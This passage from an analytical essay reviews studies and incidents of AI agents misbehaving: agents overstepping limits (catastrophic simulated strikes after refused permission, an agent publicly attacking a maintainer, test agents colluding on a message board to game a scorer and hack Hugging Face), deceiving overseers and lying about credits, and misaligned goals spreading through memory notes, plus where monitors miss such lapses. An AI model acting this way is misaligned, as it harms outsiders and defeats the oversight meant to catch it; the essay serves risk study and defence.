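Ordinary text about replacement doesn't reliably have this effect. When UK AISI gave four models research tasks that could lead to their own replacement, it found no confirmed sabotage. Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that arose outside any experiment. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library, turned down a code change from an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Maintainers turn down code changes all the time, and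 presumably nearly all agents whose changes are rejected do nothing of the kind.

### Are the scenarios contrived?

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, all now at least one generation old. In some scenarios the agent defended a country against invasion or tried to make it dominant, and in others it ran a biology laboratory. Another model simulated the outside world.

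In each round the agent picked an action from a fixed list, exactly one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike in the war scenarios. The agent had authority to choose the catastrophic action but could ask a superior for permission, which the superior always refused. The simulation gave each action a 75% chance of going badly and prevented the agent from fully achieving its task without neglecting other considerations.

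Most models chose the catastrophic action, at rates between 13% and 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios. In up to 80% of the runs that ended in catastrophe, depending on the model and scenario, the agent had asked for permission, been refused and gone ahead anyway. In another 9,600 of the simulations, a superior asked an agent that had acted without permission what had happened, and many models denied responsibility or blamed someone else.

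We can learn little about long runs from these numbers. Models made 71.8% of the catastrophic decisions within ten rounds, and Xu and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a model made such decisions and how many rounds it took.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues are also open to the obvious objection that their contexts are artificial. The researchers gave models a short list of actions that included a nuclear strike, made every other action fail, and then reported that models chose the strike. Their motives were better than a jailbreaker's, but the context is as contrived as one built to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot, and a model may treat it as a story in which the weapon is there to be used. In the weighted sum, they measured *p(c)* for contexts whose *w(c)* is practically zero.

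The complaint is right about the rates, and neither the 99% nor Gemini's 19 out of 20 should be used to estimate how often agents do serious harm. It is a weaker objection to the claim that obstacles can act as inducing inputs. Irregular used an everyday obstacle, a locked document, and prompts similar to ones designers already use. Neither AISI nor the maintainer who rejected the code change was trying to provoke an agent into attacking anyone. The researchers who found that Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of simulated exercises began with an unplanned attack.

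In all these cases, the agent has a goal, something blocks the permitted route, and another route is open that no rule in the context clearly forbids. These conditions are more ordinary than they look in the simulations. A storage clean-up will sometimes create them, though the staged experiments are no guide to how often.

### Planted instructions

Ordinary prompt injections are different because attackers write them to cause harm and largely decide how often an agent encounters them.

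A company can't solve this by telling its agent to ignore everything it reads in files, because some of that text should restrain it. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. The files contained a lawyer's instruction not to notify investors of their final payout until she had approved the figure. After reading these files, the model drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, and at the founder's request it removed the payment from the record. In another run, it recognised the deception and, against the founder's wishes, warned the investors. The lawyer's note and a planted order both reach the model as text in a tool result, and the model has to work out which one to heed.

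The July incident also makes the last row of the table harder to separate from the others. As part of its attack, Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to try to get them to run its malicious code. An assistant that obeyed would have been the victim of a prompt injection that no human wrote or wanted. One of the agents also left public messages with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents working on the same exercise found and used them.

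## Influence from other agents and shared memory

Any agent's output can enter another agent's context, as happened with the directions that one of AISI's agents left behind. The output may arrive as a message, a file in a shared folder, or a note in a memory that the scaffold loads at the start of each session. The agent reading it may be another company's model or the same model in a later session, and it usually gets the first agent's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

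### Requests, examples and shortcuts

Suppose the storage company runs twenty agents at once, and one of them has decided that exports of customer files are only copies. It might message the others in a deliberate attempt to persuade them to delete their exports too, because the job is behind schedule.

A storage agent might send no message to other agents and only write "deleted 40 export folders, no errors" in a shared log. Another agent that reads the log may conclude that this is how storage agents normally work in this system. If so, the first agent has unintentionally influenced the second by example.

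The agent might instead save a script that skips the storage service's slow confirmation step. Other agents run the script because it saves time. They may not know what it skips, and they don't need to have any view about customer files.

When one agent misbehaves and many others follow, the records look much the same whether the others were responding to a request, copying an example or using a shortcut. But the cause affects what we can conclude about the agents that followed. A request or an example can lead an agent to do something it would have refused on its own, while a shortcut may only give it the means to do what it was already willing to do.

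### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

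OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known flaw to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw didn't allow a break-in, which the benchmark's developers hadn't realised.

Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They examined Artifactory, the internal service from which OpenAI's agents install software packages, and noticed traces of other agents' downloads in its shared cache. On the evening of July 8, one of them began leaving messages there asking for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

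Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have produced the right answer without breaking into anything. They held back because they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agent that started the board told a newcomer about the check as though it were a fact, and the newcomer went on to organise much of the effort to get round it. Like the storage agent's hasty note about a folder, the wrong guess could mislead whoever read it, and this shared record had hundreds of readers.

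The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. One recruiter tried to persuade an agent by arguing that the agent had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. Several agents did wreck their runs in such experiments.

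The attack on Hugging Face seems to have spread more through shared tools than through argument. The agents hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered that uploading a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted its own version. Hundreds left their other projects to use it, and about 700 joined the attack.

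The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. Other agents wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and equipment that the group could share. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the board and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents also tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers, mostly to fool the scorer and rarely to deceive people.

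An internal OpenAI model that the report calls "highly persistent" accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. The incident is therefore much better evidence about one unusual model than about agents in general.

The investigators couldn't run that model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too long for people to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators but supplied the computing, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

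OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. These limits excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as how the behaviour arose in training. If training had rewarded agents that used such boards, the July agents may already have been inclined to use them.

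### Would the joiners have attacked alone?

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Part of this figure reflects selection rather than influence from other agents. Agents mostly found the board while searching for a way to cheat, so the 533 as a group had already shown some willingness to break the rules. The great majority of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part.

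The agents also had a lot in common before they read anything from one another. Most probably ran on the same model, many had impossible tasks, and the same published paper had misled them about the scorer. Agents with the same problem can reach the same bad solution independently. AISI's agents attacked outsiders without an organised board to encourage them.

Agents that had spent days on other ways to cheat switched to Hugging Face within hours of reading posts that described a working method, which suggests that the posts influenced them. But they would also have switched this quickly if they had been willing all along and had lacked only the method. Agents could also resist the influence, since at least one recognised the malicious datasets as an attack and decided to stay away.

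Researchers could separate these explanations by giving copies of one model the same impossible task, in a sealed network with an imitation of Hugging Face, and varying only what the agents can read.

| What the agents can read | What many attacks would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | They would have attacked alone |
| The credentials and the working method, without comment | They were willing but lacked the means |
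| Reports from agents that have joined, without the method | They follow an example |
| Requests to join, without the method | Messages persuade them |
| The whole board | This is the total effect, for comparison |

The researchers would have to assign agents to these conditions at random, because agents that find a board on their own are a self-selected group. They would also need to include agents with solvable tasks, to test whether the board could draw in agents that had no reason to cheat.

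They would also need many separate boards. Agents on one board read the same posts, so 700 joiners are not 700 independent results. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of subjects by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ measures how alike members of a group are. With one group of 700, the July joiners count as about two independent agents if ρ is 0.5, and about 88 even if ρ is only 0.01.

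An easier test would use the existing transcripts. OpenAI could take a joiner's record up to the point where it read about the method, remove that message and let the model continue. This continuation test would use the model's own text, so there would be no one else's writing for the model to notice. However, it would require the internal model, which OpenAI has deactivated.

The board let one agent's rare action affect many others, whatever they would have done alone. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board during its run. A single agent will almost certainly not do it, but among 20,000 agents there is an 86% chance that at least one will. The board then becomes part of the context of every agent that finds it. In the weighted sum, a very rare context has become common, although no model has changed. The July board doesn't seem to have been a one-off, since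 other agents had started a less popular one about five hours earlier.

### A note for the next agent

The agents on the board ran at about the same time, but a memory file can influence an agent that starts long after the agent that wrote it has finished. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful goal could spread through memory files without an outside attacker.

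Each run has two sessions. In the first, a system prompt gives the agent a misaligned goal. The agent lacks a tool, permission or opportunity it needs to pursue that goal, but it can write notes to a memory. In the second session, a new agent with an ordinary system prompt gets the same memory, an unrelated task and a chance to take the harmful action. The goal has spread if the first agent's notes contain it and the second agent acts on it.

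In one scenario, the prompt leads the first agent to regard a team's wiki folder as a security risk that somebody should delete. The agent has only read permission, so it records this in a note. The next agent, which commits code changes and is allowed to delete files, reads the note, finds the folder and deletes the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

Das and colleagues built 20 scenarios and ran them on 11 models. When the first agent's prompt stated the harmful goal outright, the goal spread in 58% of runs, from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a weaker version, the prompt described only what the agent believed and valued, and gave no harmful goal and no instruction to write anything down. The goal then spread in 18% of runs, from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (These averages leave out Claude Fable 5, because its provider's filters blocked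 15 of the 20 scenarios.)

When the first agent had an ordinary prompt, no second agent ever took the harmful action. The experiment is therefore informative about *p(c)*, the chance that an agent obeys a bad note from a predecessor, but it gives no evidence that ordinary agents write such notes. The 58% and 18% figures also come from the most effective prompt for each model and scenario, which an automated search had picked. Das and colleagues claim only that this can happen, not that it happens often.

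Their results on mixed pairs matter to any company that replaces one model with another. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol copied its own weights to an outside machine in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini, a weaker model, had written it. In most such pairs, the stronger model obeyed the note nearly every time if the researchers planted it themselves. The stronger model had looked safer on its own mainly because it seldom wrote the goal down. The newer models that took over GPT-4o mini's drifting investment fund had a similar weakness.

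A harmful note in shared memory can influence agents many sessions later. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario, with up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first and final agents. In eight combinations, agents in the sessions in between added many other notes, and in five of those eight the final agent still took the harmful action nearly as often as at the start. The effect faded in the other three, which had the most harmful goals. In one of these, the agent in the eleventh session recorded a warning that the standing instruction was a rogue attempt and that nobody should follow it. Shared memory can also pass on a correction if an agent recognises the problem.

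The obvious defences helped but didn't stop the spread. Across the 156 combinations of model and scenario that allow a direct comparison, the goal spread in 71% of runs with no defence. Having a second model read each note and reject suspicious ones reduced this to 34%. This worked much better against blatant harm than against subtler misconduct, such as hiding a missed target in an average, because notes recommending such misconduct read like ordinary office policy.

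Removing the memory tool reduced the rate to 11%. The first agents still recorded the goal in 74% of sessions, by writing it to an ordinary file that the next session could open. But the scaffold had loaded the memory automatically, whereas the next agent had to come across the file during other work and open it, and most didn't. Disabling memory therefore prevented most of the harm, though the goal could still spread through files. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the spread stopped altogether. The storage agent would be harder to protect this way, because its job is to open old files.

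Das and colleagues suggest checking whether the current task justifies an action, wherever the idea came from. If today's task is to list the largest folders, a command to delete one should fail, even if a recommendation to delete it has been in the agent's notes for weeks.

### Goals that favour their own spread

A bad note is dangerous in the long run only if it reaches new agents at least as fast as people and other agents remove it. In a 2025 post, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued that long-term misaligned goals have an advantage in spreading this way, because they favour their own propagation.

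In this argument, goals spread somewhat like genes. Agents read what other agents write, and their goals differ slightly from one context to the next. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to put that goal into messages, notes and shared files, because every agent that adopts it makes success more likely. An agent that cares only about finishing its present task gains nothing from changing what other agents want after the task ends. Long-term goals could therefore become common even if they were very rare at first and no one trained a model to have them.

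The effect of such an advantage depends on how many rounds of copying occur. Suppose one context in a million contains a long-term goal, and each copy of that goal spreads to twice as many new contexts per round as each copy of a rival goal. After 20 rounds, the long-term goal will be about as common as its rivals. If the company clears its agents' shared memory after every third round, the goal reaches only about eight contexts in a million before each reset.

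One objection in the comments on Mallen's post was that short-term goals would outcompete long-term ones. An agent with a long-term goal has to spend some of its effort spreading that goal, while an agent focused on passing its current task can put all its effort into the task. Other agents with the same problem then copy whatever works. On this view, the rare goal in the example would become rarer instead of doubling.

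The July incident partly supports this objection. The aim that spread across the board was to pass the current test, and the malicious dataset spread because it looked useful for that, so no agent had to argue for a distant goal. But some agents sacrificed their own scores to help the rest, which an agent with a purely short-term interest in its own task wouldn't do. The agents seem to have acted partly from a general readiness to help others, which could be exploited to spread a long-term goal as easily as a short-term one.

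Das and colleagues come closest to measuring what Mallen's argument depends on, but they counted how often a second agent carried out the goal, not whether it went on to recruit a third. They also cite earlier experiments in which a brief warning in the system prompt almost completely protected agents from goals designed to spread by persuasion. So the conditions for runaway spread may be easy to disrupt, at least when agents are warned about it.

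### Populations left to themselves

If influence between agents tends to build up, it should appear in groups of agents that run for weeks. Akkil and colleagues' simulated towns come closest to a fair test, because no person steered the agents during the 15-day run. They conclude that agents take on the norms of those around them, and call this "normative drift".

There is only weak evidence that agents misbehave because other agents around them do. In the town with mixed models, two agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 216 of the 237 violent or dishonest acts that the software recorded, while a third Gemini agent committed only three. The two Claude agents in that town took 8,168 actions in total, and one of them committed three such acts. Claude agents committed none in a town of their own, but three acts by one agent in one run are too few to show that the other agents' behaviour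 caused them.

Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction, breaking the rules about a tenth as often when they lived with other models as when they lived only with each other. Their peaceful neighbours may have influenced them, or they may have had fewer attacks to retaliate for. Every agent in the all-Grok town had died within four days, so the high rate there comes from a short, violent period.

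Agents can also influence one another by lying, which a count of violent acts misses. In the peaceful Claude town, which looked safest, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down without a donation, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. No other town had as much confirmed deception, and no human was involved.

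Human provocation played a much bigger part in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues). In February 2026, the team set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email, a chat server, persistent memory and almost unrestricted control of their own machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another.

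In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then kept pressing it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole mail client and asked her to confirm. She approved the reset twice, and the agent carried it out, which cut off its access to its own mail.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for any failure they could provoke, and gave no failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against exposing an agent to people its owner doesn't trust. Their agents' behavior when left alone is more informative here. The agents rarely used the tools that would have let them start work by themselves, and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Agents like these wouldn't have set up a message board, which is another reason to attribute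 the events of July partly to one very persistent model.

The largest gathering of agents so far is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that registered 2.6 million in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that safety will inevitably decay in any society of agents that keeps learning from itself without outside correction.

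In theory, models that train on samples of their own output could gradually lose cautious responses that they rarely need. A response that a model gives once in 1,000 tries has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and if it is absent, nothing in that round of training reinforces it.

The conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that a closed system can't gain information about human values but leaves open that it keeps all it had. The decline comes from an added assumption that responses missing from the sample become rarer. The theory also concerns agents whose weights change, whereas agents on a forum, like the storage agent, normally keep the same weights and only read new text.

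The forum examples show agents going along with one another. After one agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, others announced that they had joined and began writing doctrine. In a thread on destroying human civilisation, some agents treated the plan as an academic exercise and added details. But these threads were selected, and owners can tell their agents what to post. For example, one thread that Wang and colleagues discuss began with a user urging AIs to go on strike and overthrow humanity. The agent that answered just repeated the same bland compliment, so the thread shows neither persuasion nor rebellion.

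Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled test on a single small model, Qwen3-8B, over 20 rounds. When the agents retrained on their own questions and answers, the average harmfulness of their responses to jailbreak attempts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. When they kept their weights fixed and pooled what they learned in a shared memory, their resistance to jailbreaks fell more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster. The second result applies to the storage company, whose agents share notes and don't retrain. It suggests that errors in those notes may be a more immediate worry than weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

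### Grok in July 2025

The clearest case with real users predates all of these experiments. On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies to ordinary accounts.

In its apology a few days later, xAI blamed an update to the software that feeds the chatbot, not the underlying model. The update had restored outdated instructions telling Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. For about 16 hours, users' posts, including extremist ones, influenced the chatbot's replies, and it tended to reinforce hateful remarks made earlier in a thread instead of declining to join in. xAI removed the code.

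No one at xAI was trying to jailbreak Grok, so the restored instructions fit the definition of a natural trigger. The posts are harder to classify because some users surely set out to provoke the chatbot, while others wrote what they would have written anyway. Before the update, the same posts mostly did not have this effect. The instructions and the posts induced the behavior together, and testing either one alone might have revealed little wrong.

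xAI attributed the influence to people and didn't report that Grok had picked up the persona from its own earlier posts. That could easily have happened, since a chatbot that reads a public thread also reads its own replies and other people's jokes about them. The episode shows, as the laboratory studies can't, that a scaffold change made for other purposes can expose a deployed model to bad examples from the people it talks to, in every conversation at once.

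## How likely the triggers are in ordinary operation

The storage company wants to know how many of its ordinary two-day jobs will end with deleted customer files when nobody is attacking the agent. None of the experiments or incidents so far shows how often this happens, because the rate in each one depends on conditions that the people running the agents had set up, knowingly or by mistake.

| Source | Event counted | Rate | Out of | What the set-up included |
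|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | Harmful answer | 60–95% | 313 requests per model | Only harmful requests; small open models |
| Ying and colleagues, limits missing | Unauthorised action that took effect | 55% and 62% | 300 and 250 runs | Limits removed on purpose; forbidden tool available |
| Ying and colleagues, limits in context | The same | 9.3% and 0% | 300 and 250 runs | Forbidden tool available |
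| Wang and colleagues, inbox test | Emails deleted without approval | 30% | 100 sessions | One open model; a scripted message to carry on |
| Menon and colleagues | Drift to the wrong goal | About 0% for newer models | 10 runs per model | Constant pressure, but a very emphatic prompt |
| AISI | Action against outsiders | 8% | 122 runs | Filters off; open internet; some wrong prompts |
| Wijk and colleagues | Joining the attack on Hugging Face | A few per cent at most | Tens of thousands of agents | Hacking tasks, some of them impossible |

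Most of these conditions raise the rate, but some lower it. The drift experiment used a more emphatic prompt than most companies write, and its runs lasted only 30 steps. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The choice of task can matter more than anything else in the table. The 9.3% failure rate for agents that could still read their limits comes from 28 failures. Judging by Ying and colleagues' breakdown by task and model, all 28 happened in one of the six kinds of work, recovering a research artifact, where the forbidden step was contacting an outside system. DeepSeek-V4-flash and MiniMax-M2.7 each took that step in all ten runs, GPT-5.6 Luna did in eight of ten, and the other two models never did. In the other five kinds of work, no agent broke a limit it could still read. The rate should therefore be far above 9.3% for a company whose jobs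 resemble artifact recovery and far below it for most others.

The weighted sum can turn such results into a rate for ordinary use only if the weights are known. Suppose, with invented weights, that the summary drops the company's rule in 5% of storage jobs, and that the agent could easily make a forbidden deletion in 10% of jobs, whether or not the summary keeps the rule. At a 55% failure rate, the jobs with both problems add 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.55, or about 0.3% of all jobs. The jobs that keep the rule add 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.093, or about 0.9%, if they resemble the first six kinds of work, and nothing if they resemble the ten kinds in the later experiment. The total is then between 0.3% and 1.2%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the jobs where the summary keeps the rule.

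### Reading what agents have done

The obvious way to estimate these likelihoods is to read a sample of real runs and count the failures. AI companies use automated monitors to do a version of this, because people can't read millions of transcripts.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, gives one of the few published rates from real use. The model occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles. In fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%), the monitoring pipeline detected that the model had also been dishonest about such an action or made it harder to notice.

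The storage company needs to convert that figure from completions to jobs. A completion is one response from the model, so a job of 1,000 steps has about 1,000 of them. If every dishonest completion fell in a different job, up to 0.2% of jobs would contain one, or 20 in 10,000. The share would be lower if some jobs contained several. The original figure covers only the concealment, not the overreach itself, which Anthropic describes as occasional.

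A count like this also leaves out any lapses the monitor misses, and short lapses are easiest to miss in long runs. Anthropic tested two versions of its monitor on a set of hard cases, and they caught 90% and 87%. With 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript before each case, they caught 68% and 63%. With the same amount of harmless text after each case as well, they caught 5% and 32%. Anthropic notes that this last test is less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times within a transcript.

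A second stage discards 95% of what the monitor flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more serious kinds of sabotage. The storage company fears this kind of accidental mass deletion most.

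A company can correct for known gaps in its monitoring. If its monitor covers 40% of jobs and catches 60% of the lapses in them, six detected lapses imply about 25 in total. This assumes that the unmonitored jobs resemble the monitored ones. Anthropic's offline monitoring left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most evaluations, so its unmonitored jobs weren't a random sample.

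### Restarting ordinary runs

A finished run shows only one outcome for each context, so a tester can learn more by cutting the log of an ordinary run at some step and letting the model continue from there many times in a copy of the environment.

Suppose one storage job in 200 reaches a state from which the agent deletes customer files 40% of the time. In 1,000 finished jobs, the company should expect five such states and two deletions, which are easy to miss or dismiss as bad luck. If the company restarts each job 100 times from each of several points, the five bad states should produce about 40 deletions each, and the tester can look at what those five contexts have in common.

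This method gets *w(c)* from ordinary work and *p(c)* from the repeated attempts. The model is continuing its own text, so there is no foreign prefill for it to detect. The experiments described so far didn't select their runs this way. For one takeover test, Menon and colleagues used a single GPT-4o mini run, chosen because it had drifted. Continuing it ten times shows how a model handles that record, but not how it would handle others. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise restarted the worst run of the July incident.

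Restarting has limits too. The copy of the environment has to answer the agent's commands, and a model that detects invented tool results may act differently, as GPT-6 Astra might have in the simulated hacking exercises. The logs also contain only situations that have already come up, so they won't include a customer's first file in a new format or the first day with a new billing agent. If one job in 50,000 reaches a bad state, restarting 1,000 of them will probably miss it.

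### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a sample that contains none. For each query, they estimated *p(c)*, the chance that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and these small chances give information that a list of refusals does not.

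They then looked at how the highest of these chances grows as the sample gets larger. They gave each query a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. If you plot the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score, the top end of the plot is close to a straight line with some slope *a* and intercept *b*. If *Q* is the score that only the top one in *n* queries exceeds, then

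log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample, put in a larger *n*, solved for *Q* and converted it back to a probability.

For example, the storage company could collect 1,000 contexts in which its agent decides about a deletion, and run the agent many times from each. If the riskiest one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a wrong deletion, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least a 1% chance, those two points give *a* ≈ −5.7 and *b* ≈ −15.6. In powers of ten, 0.1% is 10⁻³ and 1% is 10⁻², so raising *n* from 100 to 1,000 cut the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in *n* cuts it by a third again.

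| Riskiest context in | Exponent | Chance of a wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% (forecast) |

If the same line describes all the contexts, a tester who ran each of the 1,000 contexts once would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one wrong deletion. In 100,000 such decisions, the company should expect about seven wrong deletions.

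The forecasts did fairly well. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their sample sizes for this kind of test, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. They also generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely each assistant was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a company would need a forecast.

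Applying this to agents is a bigger step than the accuracy suggests. Jones and colleagues tested single queries on Claude models from 2024, and in most of the experiments they could read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. The probability of a delete command that follows 300 steps of reasoning can't be read that way, so someone would have to estimate it by repeated sampling. They also assumed that later queries come from the same mix as the sample, and extrapolated no more than three orders of magnitude beyond it. The line therefore describes the tail of contexts like those already collected, and doesn't cover a new kind of context created by a compaction bug.

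Jones and colleagues contrast their method with searching for failures by optimising the prompt, as jailbreakers do. Such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones caused by prompts it doesn't try. The same applies to natural triggers, since a company can patch every jailbreak its testers find without learning whether its agent's own summaries are safe.

### Copies that fail together

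All three methods are weaker when failures aren't independent, and the rates in the table don't show that many of the failures were connected. AISI says the 19 actions it counted clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them a single line of activity by one agent. Some later agents reused an earlier one's accounts, so ten runs out of 122 is evidence of fewer than ten separate failures.

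The Hugging Face attack is a more extreme case. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran joined it, which is a few per cent, but another batch of the same size would be unlikely to reproduce that figure. The number joining might be close to zero if no agent posted a working method where the others could see it, and it could again be in the hundreds if one did.

Anthropic's case for monitoring relies on a model's decisions to attack being nearly independent of each other. Its monitors won't catch every attack, but it argues that a model willing to attack once would probably do so again, giving the monitors another chance. Suppose the model attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* good opportunities, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This is largest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), which is 44% for three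 opportunities and falls towards 37% as *n* grows. So even at that rate, the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

Monitoring that relies on repeated chances to catch misbehavior can fail in two ways when those chances aren't independent. If a faulty memory file makes a hundred copies misbehave in the same hour, a monitor has plenty to catch, but all the damage may come before anyone reads the first alert. If the trigger arises only once, as in a one-off data migration, the monitor has only one chance to catch the misbehavior. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts so as to discourage later attacks, and it relies on this kind of monitoring only for damage that people can undo, which may exclude deleted customer files.

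### A model that changes after release

Alex Mallen's 2026 Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, questions the assumption behind pre-release testing that a model will behave in much the same way after release. It concludes that a model with largely benign motivations at release could acquire dangerous ones in use, and that this is the most plausible route to a model that consistently works against its developers in the near future. An earlier post by Mallen claimed that long-term goals favour their own spread.

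Mallen's reason is that this route takes less skill than the better-known one, in which a model comes out of training with hidden bad goals and has to conceal them through every test and still act on them later. A model that picks up a bad goal during real work has nothing to hide when testers examine it. His example is a model that considers ambitious strategies only once it is clearly in the real world, with more computing power and influence within reach. The goal could then spread to other copies through shared code or the internet. A copy that broke into the company's systems could also alter memory files and system prompts, or tamper with the servers that run the model.

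Mallen calls this "still quite unlikely right now" because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. He cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as an example of a character trait that spread in deployment, but the example is doubtful because xAI didn't report that the chatbot had copied itself.

He also reviewed what developers had published about this risk. In his reading, the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contain no substantive analysis of loss of control, though OpenAI's has more relevant evidence, for example on monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark gives an overall assessment of loss of control but leaves out spread during deployment. He thought only Anthropic had dealt with spread reasonably well.

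Anthropic gives several reasons why spread would probably be noticed. If a Claude instance in its coding tool came across something that set off bad behaviour, it could pass this on only by pushing code, sending internal messages or asking people to post things for it, and automated monitors or employees read those text channels. If a strange piece of text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably see it. A first attempt would also probably fail and leave evidence. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to a single session that continues past its context window through compaction. It conceded that copies might find channels nobody watches, or spread a goal through the open internet, but considered both risks low for a model with few outside users.

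The July incident at OpenAI partly tests this. The agents found a channel, and about 1,200 had used it within days. Anthropic limits its claim to deployments with safeguards like its own. The July agents were in an evaluation, and Anthropic's offline monitoring mostly doesn't cover evaluations either. So the incident is weak evidence about ordinary office use, but it counts against assuming that someone will notice in time wherever agents run in large numbers.

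Anthropic's reasons also apply to some natural triggers better than others, because they concern unusual text that spreads, such as a secret plan or a strange prompt. If the storage agent's summary omits the rule about customer files, a monitor or an employee has no unusual text to find, and the first visible sign is the deletion.

Mallen's main complaint about Anthropic is that its analysis of spread looks like an afterthought. The section on targeted sabotage of safety research does cite the analysis as a reason copies would struggle to coordinate, so Mallen isn't quite right that no later section refers to it. But the overall alignment assessment, where the analysis matters most, doesn't use it. He wants Anthropic to add spread as a separate risk pathway and to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its deployment.

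### What an uneventful record predicts

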